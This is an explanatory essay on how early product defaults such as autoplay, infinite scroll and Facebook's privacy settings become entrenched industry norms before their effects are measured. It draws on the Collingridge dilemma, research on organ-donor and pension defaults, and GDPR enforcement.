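# How Early Product Defaults Become Norms Before Evidence of Harm Arrives, and How AI Rules Can Stay Revisable

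## Defaults, norms and the problem of timing

Netflix's autoplay feature, which plays the next episode of a series automatically, is on by default. As the closing credits approach, a button appears, and if the viewer does nothing for five seconds, the next episode plays. Viewers can turn autoplay off. On a phone, they reach the switch through a profile tab, a menu and a page for managing profiles, according to Netflix's *How to autoplay the next episode*.

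Autoplay is an example of a default, a setting or behaviour that a product has unless the user changes it. Someone chose that default and could have chosen differently. YouTube turns autoplay on by default for adults and off for users aged 13 to 17, according to its 2025 help page *Autoplay videos*. YouTube's autoplay stops after 30 minutes without activity on a mobile network and after four hours on Wi-Fi, according to *Auto-play videos*, a later version of the page.

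Such choices matter because people tend to end up with whichever option is preset, which researchers call the default effect. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) recruited 76 regular Netflix viewers in the United States and randomly assigned half of them to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, then compared everyone's viewing records with the six months before. Without autoplay, people watched about 21 minutes less a day, and their sessions were about 17 minutes shorter. The sample was small and excluded anyone who had already switched autoplay off, so the figures describe people who had kept the default.

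A default that enough products share can become an interaction norm, a shared expectation of how a kind of product and its users behave towards each other. Disney+, Amazon Prime Video and other services now queue and start the next programme much as Netflix does. Before autoplay, the end of an episode was a stopping cue, a point at which a user must decide whether to go on, and viewers had to ask for another episode if they wanted one. With autoplay, the next episode starts if they do nothing. Viewers come to expect this, and designers of new services learn that they do.

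Norms make designs hard to reverse. Lock-in is the state in which changing a design is much harder than choosing differently at the start would have been. Autoplay is easy to turn off in software, since one switch controls it. It is hard to abandon mostly because viewers have come to expect it and would take its absence for a fault, while rivals would keep it. A service that dropped autoplay when others did not would probably lose viewing time. Early choices that later events reinforce in this way produce path dependence, even if those choices were not made carefully.

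### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can still control a technology in its early stages, but it does not know enough about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

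Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 anyone with authority could have altered its design and use without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution, leaded petrol or what cars would do to social life. Today everyone can see those effects, and cities, industries and habits all depend on the car. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, puts the argument in the form of a logical dilemma:

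- Either people try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early, or they try to control it by reacting to consequences as they appear.
- If they predict, they fail, because early predictions are unreliable.
- If they react, they fail, because the technology has become rigid.
- So the attempt fails either way.

A technology becomes hard to change because other technologies adapt to it, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and Genus and Stirling connect it with lock-in, an idea the economist Brian Arthur developed in 1989. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The spread of a technology therefore both reveals its effects and entrenches it, and waiting longer before release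 would supply only part of the missing evidence.

The evidence lag is the time between a design's wide adoption and the first sound measurement of its effects. During this lag, the design can become more entrenched before anyone can tell whether it should.

Most attempts to escape the dilemma have tried to improve prediction. Collingridge thought this hopeless for new technologies, and proposed preferring decisions that are easy to correct. In his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is easy to correct when a mistake "can be discovered quickly and cheaply", does little damage in the meantime, and costs little to undo. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody can know that cost beforehand, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. He also advised keeping several technical options available, to avoid depending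 on any one. The projects he criticised, such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle, had long lead times, large units and high capital costs, and needed specialised infrastructure.

By those criteria, a software setting looks like the easiest kind of decision to correct, because it has hardly any lead time and a company can change it for everybody at once. The Netflix experiment also shows that letting users turn off a default helps researchers measure its effects. The researchers could run the experiment only because Netflix had added the off switch in 2020 and data protection law let participants ask for their own records.

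Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some prediction of future mistakes. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either. The mistakes may also prove trivial or rare, in which case the money would have been better spent elsewhere. Croy makes a weaker proposal than Collingridge's, which is that some of the alternatives under development should always be easy to correct. He also thinks the choice between early ignorance and late knowledge is too stark, since most technologies allow predictions of some reliability. An electric car in 1990 was new, but people could predict a good deal about it from decades of experience with ordinary cars.

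This seriously weakens Collingridge's advice as a universal rule. The objection has less force where flexibility is easy to provide, as with a setting that already has a switch. Collingridge also wanted affected people to take part in decisions about technology, but Genus and Stirling point out that he did not say how to identify them beforehand or how to give them influence against more powerful interests. This gap may matter more for defaults, because the company alone usually chooses them.

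### Harmful, hard to change, or unknown

A default can be harmful, hard to change or poorly understood, and complaints often fail to separate these problems. Each can occur without the others. A phone that ships with a painfully loud ringer has a harmful default, but owners notice at once and the maker can correct it in an update. The shape of a country's wall sockets is about as hard to change as a design can be, because the country would have to change its buildings and appliances too, but engineers understand sockets well and have made them fairly safe. A shopping site that moves its search box does not know what customers will do, but it can move the box back the following week.

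The problem of timing arises only when a default harms people, nobody has yet measured the harm, and the default becomes harder to change in the meantime. If the harm is obvious from the start, people can act while the default is still easy to change. If the default stays easy to change, late evidence is still useful. If the default is harmless, not having measured its effects does no harm.

People deciding whether to act on a default never have all the relevant information in time, because they cannot know whether it is harmful until someone has measured its effects. They can see how fast it is spreading, how much other people are building around it, and whether anyone is measuring its effects. Early precautions have to be based on those signs.

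Lock-in can also slow the acceptance of evidence, because widely used products can in effect face a higher standard of proof. The U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) quotes a 1959 review in which public health scientists weighed the objections to research linking smoking with lung cancer. They judged that the same findings would have counted as "beyond dispute" if they had been about a new product without hundreds of millions of addicted users and a large industry behind it.

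### Five designs and their dates

The dates below are approximate. Evidence means a careful measurement of what the design does to its users or how they respond to it, which may not prove harm. The last column lists the first binding rule that addressed the effect.

| Design | Wide adoption | First sound evidence | First binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 1920s | 1950 | 1965 (US) |
| Default privacy settings | 2005 | 2005 | 2018 (EU) |
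| Infinite scroll | early 2010s | unsettled | none by 2024 (US federal) |
| Autoplay | 2015 | 2024 | none by 2024 (US federal) |
| AI assistants | 2023 | 2025, partial | 2025, partial |

Cigarettes have no single year of adoption. Americans smoked 54 per person in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, according to the CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999). The 1920s are a reasonable choice because women also began to take up smoking then. The evidence date is that of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's study, which *Maintaining momentum*, a review of lung cancer research, places among the first more definitive results. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* describes two German studies, from 1939 and 1943, that had used the same method of comparing the smoking histories of patients and healthy people, but English-language researchers rarely cited them until much later.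 The evidence therefore lagged adoption by 10 to 30 years, depending on the starting year and the study chosen. The warning-label law (U.S. Congress, 1965) took effect in January 1966. In the first two decades of the century, 15 American states had banned the sale, manufacture, possession or use of cigarettes, but campaigners had argued mainly from morals and social order.

Evidence about default privacy settings arrived with almost no lag. *Information Revelation and Privacy in Online Social Networks* (Gross and Acquisti, 2005) examined more than 4,000 Carnegie Mellon University profiles on Facebook while social networks were still reaching mass use. By default, any user at the same college could read a student's profile, and only a minimal percentage of students had changed the settings. The study measured exposure but not how much harm followed. The first general rule on such defaults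 came thirteen years later, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which has applied since 25 May 2018 (*Art. 99 GDPR*, gdpr-info.eu). It bars companies from making personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual chooses to. *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2019) makes clear that this duty also covers systems built before the law.

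The 2015 date for autoplay is the year YouTube introduced it, according to Alphr's *How to Turn Off Autoplay on YouTube*, a guide on a consumer technology site. The evidence date is the date of the Netflix experiment, whose researchers knew of no earlier measurement of autoplay's effect on subscription video services. By then, American legislators had introduced bills against autoplay but had not passed them.

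The rows for infinite scroll (a page that keeps loading as the user moves down it) and AI assistants are less precise. Researchers have usually studied infinite scroll together with the feeds that use it, so its own effect is hard to date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it came into general use during 2023. Early randomised trials of chatbot use and the first American state laws on companion chatbots both date from 2025, and they cover only part of what an assistant does by default.

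### Spreading before evidence

The main objection to treating the order of events in the table as a problem is that many early defaults prove harmless or good. Email services turned on spam filters for everyone without first running a controlled trial, and few people want them off. Even autoplay has defenders. Participants in the Netflix experiment were split on whether its drawbacks outweighed its convenience, though they had not seen the results when they answered.

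The objection is right that spreading before evidence is not itself a fault. A rule that held back every new default until someone had measured its effects would often prevent the use that makes measurement possible, and it would delay good defaults along with bad ones. But a company can release a default on little evidence and still keep a working alternative and records that outsiders can examine. Whether these precautions are worthwhile depends on how bad the mistake might be. Croy seems right, against Collingridge, that somebody has to make a rough estimate of this, however new the technology is.

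## Why people keep the settings they are given

A working alternative to a default helps only the people who switch to it, and many never do. Researchers have several explanations, which call for different remedies.

One reason people keep the settings they are given is that changing them takes time and attention. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) estimated how large this cost would have to be to explain how employees behave after automatic enrolment in a workplace pension. Using data from more than 100 American plans and a British panel, it found that a switching cost of about $250 fitted the observed patterns, lower than earlier estimates.

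People may also treat a preset option as a recommendation from whoever chose it. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls this endorsement, and cites an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

People can also judge the other options against the preset. Psychologists have found that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, a pattern called loss aversion. Someone who already has the preset option may therefore see any change as giving something up. In another study that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe, merely labelling a policy as the status quo made it more attractive.

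Finally, people may not know that a choice exists. Experiments on defaults seldom capture this, because participants usually have the choice in front of them. Users of a phone app may have to go through several menus to find it.

If people keep a default mainly because changing it takes effort, making it easier to change should help. If they don't know they have a choice, the company has to tell them. Neither remedy helps much when users take the default as good advice.

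### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people had to sign up to be donors, and another to a state where everyone was a donor unless they refused. A third group had to choose with nothing preset. Of those who were donors by default, 82% agreed to be donors, compared with 42% of those who had to sign up and 79% of those with no preset. Participants could change their answer with one click, so effort explains little of the gap. The third group's answers suggest that the sign-up default kept out many people who were willing to donate.

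Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the four that required people to sign up as organ donors, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) had signed up. In countries that presumed consent, between 86% (Sweden) and nearly 100% (Austria) counted as donors. The Dutch rate hardly changed after the government sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of under 16 million.

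These percentages are among the best-known results in behavioural science, and people often misread them. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, objects to popular accounts that present them as the share of people willing to donate. In a presumed-consent country, the figure counts everyone who has not refused, including people who have never heard of the register, so it measures people's legal status rather than their decisions.

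The effect on actual donations was much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presumed consent raised the number of donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of about 16%, after allowing for transplant facilities, education and religion. Families can still object, doctors may hesitate to rely on a default, and hospitals need staff and equipment to use the organs. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and stresses investment in hospitals.

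Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a workplace retirement account, unless they opted out. Of the employees hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before, even though the earlier group had had longer to sign up. Many of the new savers also kept the preset contribution rate and fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

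*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examines how much more employees ended up saving at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. The new rules applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the paper compares 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

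Extrapolating from the first year of employment, as early studies had encouraged people to do, gave an average gain of 2.6% of income. The fuller calculation gave 0.6%. Choi and colleagues found four main reasons for the difference:

- Employees whom nobody had enrolled raised their own contributions over time and closed much of the gap.
- Many people refused the yearly increases. In a wider sample of 21 plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, and by the third the figure had fallen to 29%. An earlier study had suggested that about 85% would accept.
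- Many left their jobs before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions.
- People who left took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

Nine firms are a small sample, and acceptance of the increases is higher, at around 60%, in plans at Vanguard, a large pension provider. When Choi and colleagues reran their calculation with Vanguard's rates, the gain at the firms with automatic increases rose by only 0.4% of income.

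Choukhmane also found that the gains from automatic enrolment were large after 12 months and had shrunk considerably after 36, although it still made savings less unequal. *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings* (Berk, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports on several British workplace experiments. In one, automatic enrolment raised participation in a savings scheme by 48 percentage points, but nine months later the average balance was only £114 higher.

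In both fields the default strongly affected people's recorded status but had a much weaker effect on the outcome the policy was meant to improve. How far this applies to product settings depends on how directly the setting produces the outcome. A pension saver can undo the effect of enrolment later by withdrawing money, and an unenrolled colleague can catch up. When a social network shows a student's phone number to a whole university, the setting itself exposes the number, and other users can copy it before the student changes the setting. Applying the discount that Choi and colleagues found may therefore underestimate the effect of some privacy defaults.

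### How large the effect is on average

Jachimowicz and colleagues collected 58 comparisons, covering 73,675 people, between presetting an option that people could decline and making them ask for it. On average, presetting an option raised its take-up by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was a simple yes or no. Forty-six comparisons showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect and two showed a negative one.

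Effects varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any single default. Defaults had stronger effects on consumer purchases than on other choices, and weaker effects on environmental ones. Two trained raters also scored each study for how far its design relied on endorsement, on the sense of already having the preset option, and on ease. Designs that relied more on the first two tended to have larger effects. Ease had no detectable influence, but this result is tentative because the raters were making rough judgements and few studies had varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments and companies do change how hard it is to opt out. Chile once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement.

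White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, tested whether people rely more on the preset option when they are in a hurry. They ran four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and pooled the results with four pilot studies. They found that the default had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. This matters for software because many people face privacy choices while installing an app they want to use immediately.

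Publication bias raises a more serious doubt. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies can be too high. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. The corrected paper reports an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and 0.62 for defaults. It also reports moderate publication bias and acknowledges that the true effects are probably smaller.

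Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates which results are missing. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the group that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They called the evidence on this group undecided, a weaker claim than their title suggests. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one.

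Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also got corrected averages close to zero in a separate reanalysis, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. They still named defaults as one of the few exceptions to their pessimism, citing Jachimowicz and colleagues. Goldstein, who co-wrote the organ donation study, also co-wrote this paper, so the critics who made the exception were not wholly independent.

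An average near zero can also hide real effects. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction methods assume true effects spread evenly around their average. Because 91% of the published results are positive, this assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. The data would fit just as well if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. Even under the method Maier and colleagues used, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

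Some of the variation comes from how researchers measured the outcome. In the data, one cafeteria study of larger portions has a very large effect of 3.08 standard deviations, because everyone who finished the main dish received the same score, which left very little variation to divide by. Measured by calories over the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the original average and the corrected ones are meaningless because they combine results that cannot sensibly be combined.

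The evidence on defaults is stronger than the evidence on nudges as a whole, but it also has weaknesses. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies and concluded that, if anything, large effects were underreported. They also warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. A separate review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, puts the effect of defaults at 0.58 from 14 observations, with a range from 0.17 to 1.00. So defaults probably shift choices in most settings, but 27 points is a poor forecast for any particular product. A company or regulator that wants to know the size of the effect has to measure it in that product, as the Netflix researchers did with autoplay.

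### Facebook's changing audience

Nearly all the Carnegie Mellon students in Gross and Acquisti's 2005 study had kept Facebook's default setting, which made their profiles visible to everyone at their college. About 91% of the profiles included a photograph, 88% a birth date and 40% a phone number.

Those figures alone could not show whether students wanted such a large audience or had never looked for the setting. The following year, the same researchers surveyed the university's Facebook members and found that a sizeable minority did not know how visible their profiles were. We cannot conclude that these students agreed with the default just because they kept it.

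Fred Stutzman, Gross and Acquisti followed 5,076 of the university's Facebook users from 2005 to 2011 and published the results in 2013. Each year, users showed less of their information to strangers in the university network, until changes Facebook made in 2009 and 2010 halted the trend and reversed it for some kinds of information. Over the same period, users disclosed more to their Facebook friends, and therefore also to Facebook itself, the makers of connected apps and, indirectly, advertisers.

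The main change came in December 2009, when Facebook asked its roughly 350 million users to review their privacy settings with a new tool. The tool preselected "everyone" as the audience for several kinds of information, including status updates, for people who had never edited their settings. Facebook also made some details public for all users, including profile pictures and lists of friends, whatever they had chosen before. It later said that 35% of the people who had never edited their settings did so when the tool prompted them. The other 65% kept the company's selection, in many cases with a wider audience than before.

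The Carnegie Mellon users took about four years to move away from the original default, and Facebook reversed part of that shift in a few weeks. Pension savers in the studies by Choi and Choukhmane also moved away from their starting point over time, but their employers did not reverse those changes. A company that can change a default for existing users can keep undoing their choices unless a rule or a backlash stops it.

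In November 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with Facebook over its privacy practices. The FTC alleged that Facebook had made public some information that users had marked as private, without warning them or getting their approval. Facebook agreed to obtain people's express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed, and to undergo independent privacy audits every two years for 20 years. The agreement carried no fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the agency's claims that it had broken this agreement.

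The order covered changes to settings but left Facebook free to choose any default for new users. It protected people who had already chosen a setting, but not those who joined later and kept the default. At the time, the default audience for a new adult user's first post was the public.

In May 2014, Facebook changed that default so that new users' first posts went to friends unless they chose a wider audience. The company explained that accidentally sharing with everyone was worse than accidentally sharing only with friends. Comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes is a sound way to choose a default when nobody knows what each user wants, and Facebook could have done it in 2009.

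The change also did relatively little harm to Facebook's business. A post to friends still keeps those friends on the site, and Facebook can still use it to choose advertisements. The audience setting controlled what other users could see and did not affect the company's own access to the information.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Facebook had much more at stake in a default it did not control. Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. An advertiser could use it to learn that someone who saw an advertisement on Facebook later bought the product in a shop's app. For years apps could read this code unless the phone's owner found a setting and turned the access off, which most had not done.

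In April 2021 Apple reversed this with iOS 14.5. Apps now had to prompt users for permission to track them across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refused, or turned off all such requests in the phone's settings, the app could not read the code.

Most people said no even by the higher estimates, but estimates of how many agreed varied widely. Flurry, an analytics company, put the share in the first weeks at roughly 4% of users in the United States and 12% worldwide. AppsFlyer, which measures the results of mobile advertising, reported more than 40%. The companies used different sets of apps and counted different people. The share is higher when it covers only users who saw a prompt than when it also includes people who had blocked all prompts. Developers could also choose when to ask, and many first showed a screen explaining why they wanted permission.

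In the organ donation experiment, people who had to choose without a default answered much like those whose default was to donate, so that default roughly matched what people wanted. By contrast, when Apple made people choose about tracking, most chose the opposite of the old default. This suggests that people had kept the old default largely because changing it took effort and they didn't know they had a choice.

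The prompt was not neutral, however. Apple wrote the standard wording and named the refusal button "Ask App Not to Track", and the word "track" does not encourage agreement. Apple also sells advertising. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined the company €150 million because it considered the way Apple had implemented the prompt unnecessarily burdensome for other companies' apps and harmful to smaller publishers. Some of the people who refused might have agreed to a milder question. The refusals are good evidence that people had not actively accepted tracking, but weaker evidence of how strongly they objected to it.

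In February 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, told investors that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year, or around 8% of its 2021 revenue of nearly $118 billion. This was Meta's own estimate, and the company had reason to stress an outside cause when it also faced new competition from TikTok and a weaker economy. Its revenue fell slightly in 2022, then grew by about 16% in 2023 after it rebuilt much of its advertising system to depend less on data from other companies' apps.

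When a company's revenue depends on a default, the company has a strong reason to defend it, whatever its users want. The $10 billion figure is a rough measure of how much money depended on not asking people, and it gives some idea of what Meta would have lost by asking them voluntarily while its competitors did not. Apple could make the change because it controlled the phone and most of the cost fell on others. Meta's recovery suggests that such revenue is easier to replace than the company's warnings implied, at least for a firm with Meta's resources. Smaller companies that relied on the same data had fewer ways to adapt.

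### Data protection by default

Article 25 of the EU's GDPR requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. A company must meet this standard even for users who never open the settings. The rule applies both to the default for who can see posts on a social network and to whether a chatbot remembers conversations by default.

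EU law also limits what a company can infer from inaction. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about the online lottery company Planet49, that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent to cookies because people have to actively agree. Under that rule, the 65% of Facebook users who left the 2009 selection alone would not have consented to it.

The largest penalties involving defaults have concerned children. In September 2022 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, fined Instagram €405 million, in part because the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 had been public by default. A year later it fined TikTok €345 million over similar settings in the second half of 2020. In both cases it found breaches of Article 25 and other parts of the GDPR. The fines came two to three years after the practices at issue, so many of the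 teenagers had grown up or changed their settings by then.

Article 25 leaves companies to define their own purposes, so a company can justify collecting more data by defining its purposes broadly. The article also does not stop a company from asking users on their first day to switch off the protective setting, with a bright button for agreeing and a dull one for refusing. Regulators can challenge such designs under the GDPR's consent rules, but only case by case.

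*A Necessary Evil* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why defaults matter so much for teenagers. In the study, 11 participants aged 14 to 17 thought aloud while carrying out privacy and safety tasks on social media platforms they already used, including making an account private, managing notifications, reporting content and deleting an account. Several left confusing settings as they were. One left notifications on the default because "maybe it's the best way, the way the creators did it", treating the default as an implied recommendation.

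Participants often read extra steps as a sign of care. When Instagram asked one participant why they wanted to delete their account, the participant took the question as concern, though it also makes leaving slower. Another looked up how to deactivate an account because of unwanted messages but gave up for fear of losing it. Distrust did not necessarily lead to action either. One participant called Instagram "a necessary evil" but kept using it because the alternatives seemed no better.

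A study of eleven volunteers cannot show how common any of this is, and some participants did use the controls. They made their profiles private, blocked people who made them uncomfortable or refused friend suggestions from strangers. Participants tended to use a control when they could connect it with a problem they already had, and the controls they left alone were usually ones whose purpose they did not understand.

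Younger children may find it harder to notice that there is a setting to question. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which only three of 51 fifth graders, aged about ten or eleven, noticed a deliberately harmful privacy default. They doubt that clearer menus would solve the problem, because a longer and more visible process can make teenagers trust the platform more. They argue that platforms should have to show that a protective setting has taken effect and will last without the user's continued attention.

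## How one company's design becomes the industry standard

Users who dislike a service's defaults often cannot avoid them by switching to a rival, because the rival has the same ones. Infinite scroll and autoplay both became this common within about a decade, although the people who first built them were mostly trying to save users clicks.

### The inventors of infinite scroll

A team at Microsoft had the idea for infinite scroll before Aza Raskin, the American designer who built a version in 2006 and usually gets the credit in popular accounts. In 2005 Hugh Williams, Nick Craswell and Julie Farago were working on image search at MSN Search, which later became Bing. Williams recalls in *Ideas and Invention (and the story of Bing’s Image Search)* that they went through records of people's searches. Image search engines then showed about 20 pictures per page. In web search, users stayed on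 the first page of results for around 75% of queries. In image search they did so for only 43%, and reaching 75% of queries meant including results up to page eight. One person had gone past page twenty before clicking on a picture.

The team concluded that people wanted to see many images and were clicking through pages to reach them. It put the images on one long page that loaded more as the user scrolled, up to 1,000. A reader of Williams's blog later asked how he knew that users had been "suffering" through their clicks. Williams no longer remembered the details, but he guessed that the team had watched people use the product, timed their tasks before and after the change, and relied partly on gut feeling.

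On 14 February 2006, Microsoft applied for a patent that claims an "infinite-scroll component" (Farago, Williams and colleagues, *Object search ui and dragging object results*, 2010). Craswell is not among its nine named inventors. According to Schwartz's *Google Images Testing “Infinite Scroll” Search Results*, the design launched in March 2006 for web and image results. Microsoft dropped the web version that September because it made the results too slow.

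Raskin's company, Humanized, had meanwhile released a news reader that added more articles as the user neared the bottom of the page. *No more "more" pages?* (Matt, 2006), a post on the design blog Signal v. Noise, credits the argument for this design to Raskin's colleague Atul Varma. Raskin wrote in the comments that someone had pointed Humanized to Microsoft's version after Humanized had made its own, and that he thought Microsoft had carried out the idea badly. Others had similar ideas around the same time, including the designer Bill Scott, who published "Death to Paging!" in June 2005. His post appears in *The User Condition 02*, a chronology of web interfaces from the Institute of Network Cultures.

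Several people reached much the same design within about a year, because browsers could by then fetch new data without reloading the whole page and every designer with a long list to display had the same problem. If Raskin had never built his reader, feeds would probably still scroll endlessly.

Designers could also see early on what they were removing. Varma complained that having to click for the next page gave people "the opportunity to leave the site". The pause at the bottom of a page is a stopping cue, and in July 2006 one commenter on the Signal v. Noise post replied that it can be useful because it makes people think about what they are looking for.

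### Raskin's regret and his estimates

In 2008 Raskin was still recommending the principle to other designers. According to the summary of his conference talk, Raskin (2008), *Don't Make Me Click*, fewer clicks and choices would keep more people on a site. He told NPR in *Why infinite scroll's inventor wants to kill his creation* that he also presented infinite scroll to Twitter and Google as a more efficient interface. He now says he is sorry, and in 2026 he testified in New Mexico's case against Meta. He says companies paid for attention will use any efficient design to capture more of it, whatever its designer intended.

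His estimates of the time lost are much weaker than this explanation. In Masters of Scale's *I regret it*, he said that scrolling wastes something like half a million human lifetimes a month, but that he did not remember the exact number. Morris (2026), in *Newsletter*, attributes to him an estimate of 200,000 lifetimes a day, about twelve times the monthly rate he gave there.

The daily figure cannot be right. With a 73-year lifetime and a world population of 8.2 billion, everyone alive would have to scroll for about 16 hours a day. The monthly figure works out at about an hour and a quarter per person per day, which is possible but close to common estimates of all the time people spend on social media. It would be right only if all of that time were wasted and infinite scroll caused all of it. Estimating how much time the design adds would require comparing people who have it with similar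 people who do not.

### From image search to social feeds

Google and Amazon both tried infinite scroll on minor search services in October 2006, and neither service lasted. Google Images adopted it in July 2010, with up to 1,000 pictures on a page. *Google Image Search Gets Upgrades, Looks Like Bing* (Boulton, 2010) pointed out the resemblance to Microsoft's product.

In March 2009 Twitter replaced its "Newer" and "Older" buttons with a single "more" button that added 20 tweets to the same page. Hess (2009), in *Twitter.com finally removes their awful pagination*, welcomed the change and called the dislike of scrolling "a long-dead usability misconception". Search Engine Roundtable's *Twitter Redesign 2010* (2010) reported that in September 2010 Twitter removed the "more" button and began loading tweets as the user scrolled.

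Facebook's change began as a way to make its home page load faster. The page showed 30 stories, but people seldom looked at more than ten, so engineers loaded 15 at first and the other 15 when the user scrolled down. In the summer of 2009 an intern tested loading 30 more stories on scroll instead of 15. Among the least active quarter of users, page views and time spent rose by more than 20%, according to Facebook's *Every millisecond counts* (2009). Facebook soon adopted the longer version. The intern suggested that so few people had clicked the "Older Posts" link below the stories because they might have taken it for "a stopping point".

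### Autoplay at Netflix, Facebook and YouTube

The word autoplay covers several features with separate histories. A service can start the next video when one ends, start a video as it scrolls into view, or play a preview while the user browses.

Netflix introduced next-episode autoplay, called Post-Play, on 15 August 2012, first on the web and the PlayStation 3 (The Next Web, *Netflix introduces post-play feature to keep you watching TV for hours*, 2012). The next episode started after 15 seconds. VentureBeat found it very similar to what Hulu, a rival streaming service, already did.

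Netflix added a switch to turn off autoplay of the next episode in January 2014, though many people date it to 2020. The company had promised the switch in October 2013, according to TechCentral.ie's *Netflix lets users disable Post-Play feature* (2014). Autoplay stayed on by default, as Engadget noted in *Netflix 'post-play' feature that automatically jumps to the next episode* (2014).

The confusion comes from a different feature, the previews with sound that Netflix began playing in 2016 when a user paused on a title while browsing. Viewers complained for years, and in February 2020 Netflix let them turn the previews off. TidBITS's *#DeathToAutoPlay* (2020) describes a switch for previews only. Syfy's *Twitter rejoices as Netflix disables autoplay* explains that others reported a broader change because Netflix's announcement, which mentioned only previews, linked to a page that also offered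 a switch for next episodes. The Quint's *Here’s How You Can Turn the Netflix Autoplay Feature Off* says that the next-episode option dated from 2014. Only the preview switch was therefore new in 2020, and the 2024 experiment on Netflix viewers relied on a switch that had existed for a decade.

YouTube began testing autoplay in late 2014. In 2015 it turned the feature on for all desktop users, according to MarTech's *Autoplay Is Now The Default For YouTube Videos*. By then, videos uploaded directly to Facebook played by default in American users' feeds, with the sound off. Digiday reported that Facebook was also testing continuous play soon after YouTube started its tests. Twitter adopted autoplay in its feed in 2015. Hale (2018) listed Reddit, Pinterest and Tumblr among the other platforms that autoplayed videos or advertisements.

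### Why rivals adopted the same designs

Companies choose many designs with A/B tests, in which they show a new version to a random group of users and compare them with users who keep the old one. Facebook's 2009 experiment was such a test. It measured page views and time spent, but not whether people were glad to have spent the extra time. A company that judges designs by time spent will therefore keep removing stopping cues, even if nobody there intends to.

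Netflix may have chosen autoplay in the same way. *Netflix's 'autoplay' button creator reveals its shocking origin story* (Ather) repeats the account of an anonymous internet user who claims to have built the feature. The user says autoplay raised hours watched more than anything else the company had tested, and that a 10-second countdown did better than 5 or 15 seconds. Nobody has confirmed who the user is, so this is weak evidence about Netflix's reasons.

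Designers also copy each other, sometimes without noticing. Ignore the Code's *New Design Patterns for the Web* (March 2009) described loading more items onto the same page, an idea its author did not think he had seen elsewhere. A reader told him that it was called infinite scrolling and that Google Reader used it. He used Google Reader every day and conceded that he might have got the idea there.

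Shared code made the design easy to copy. In 2008 the developer Paul Irish released two free plugins and a guide to when to use them (Irish, *Release*). When a visitor reached the bottom of a page, the plugin fetched the site's next page in the background, picked out the posts and added them to the current page. A blogger could install it without knowing how to program or changing the site's server. The numbered pages still existed, so the plugin was also easy to remove.

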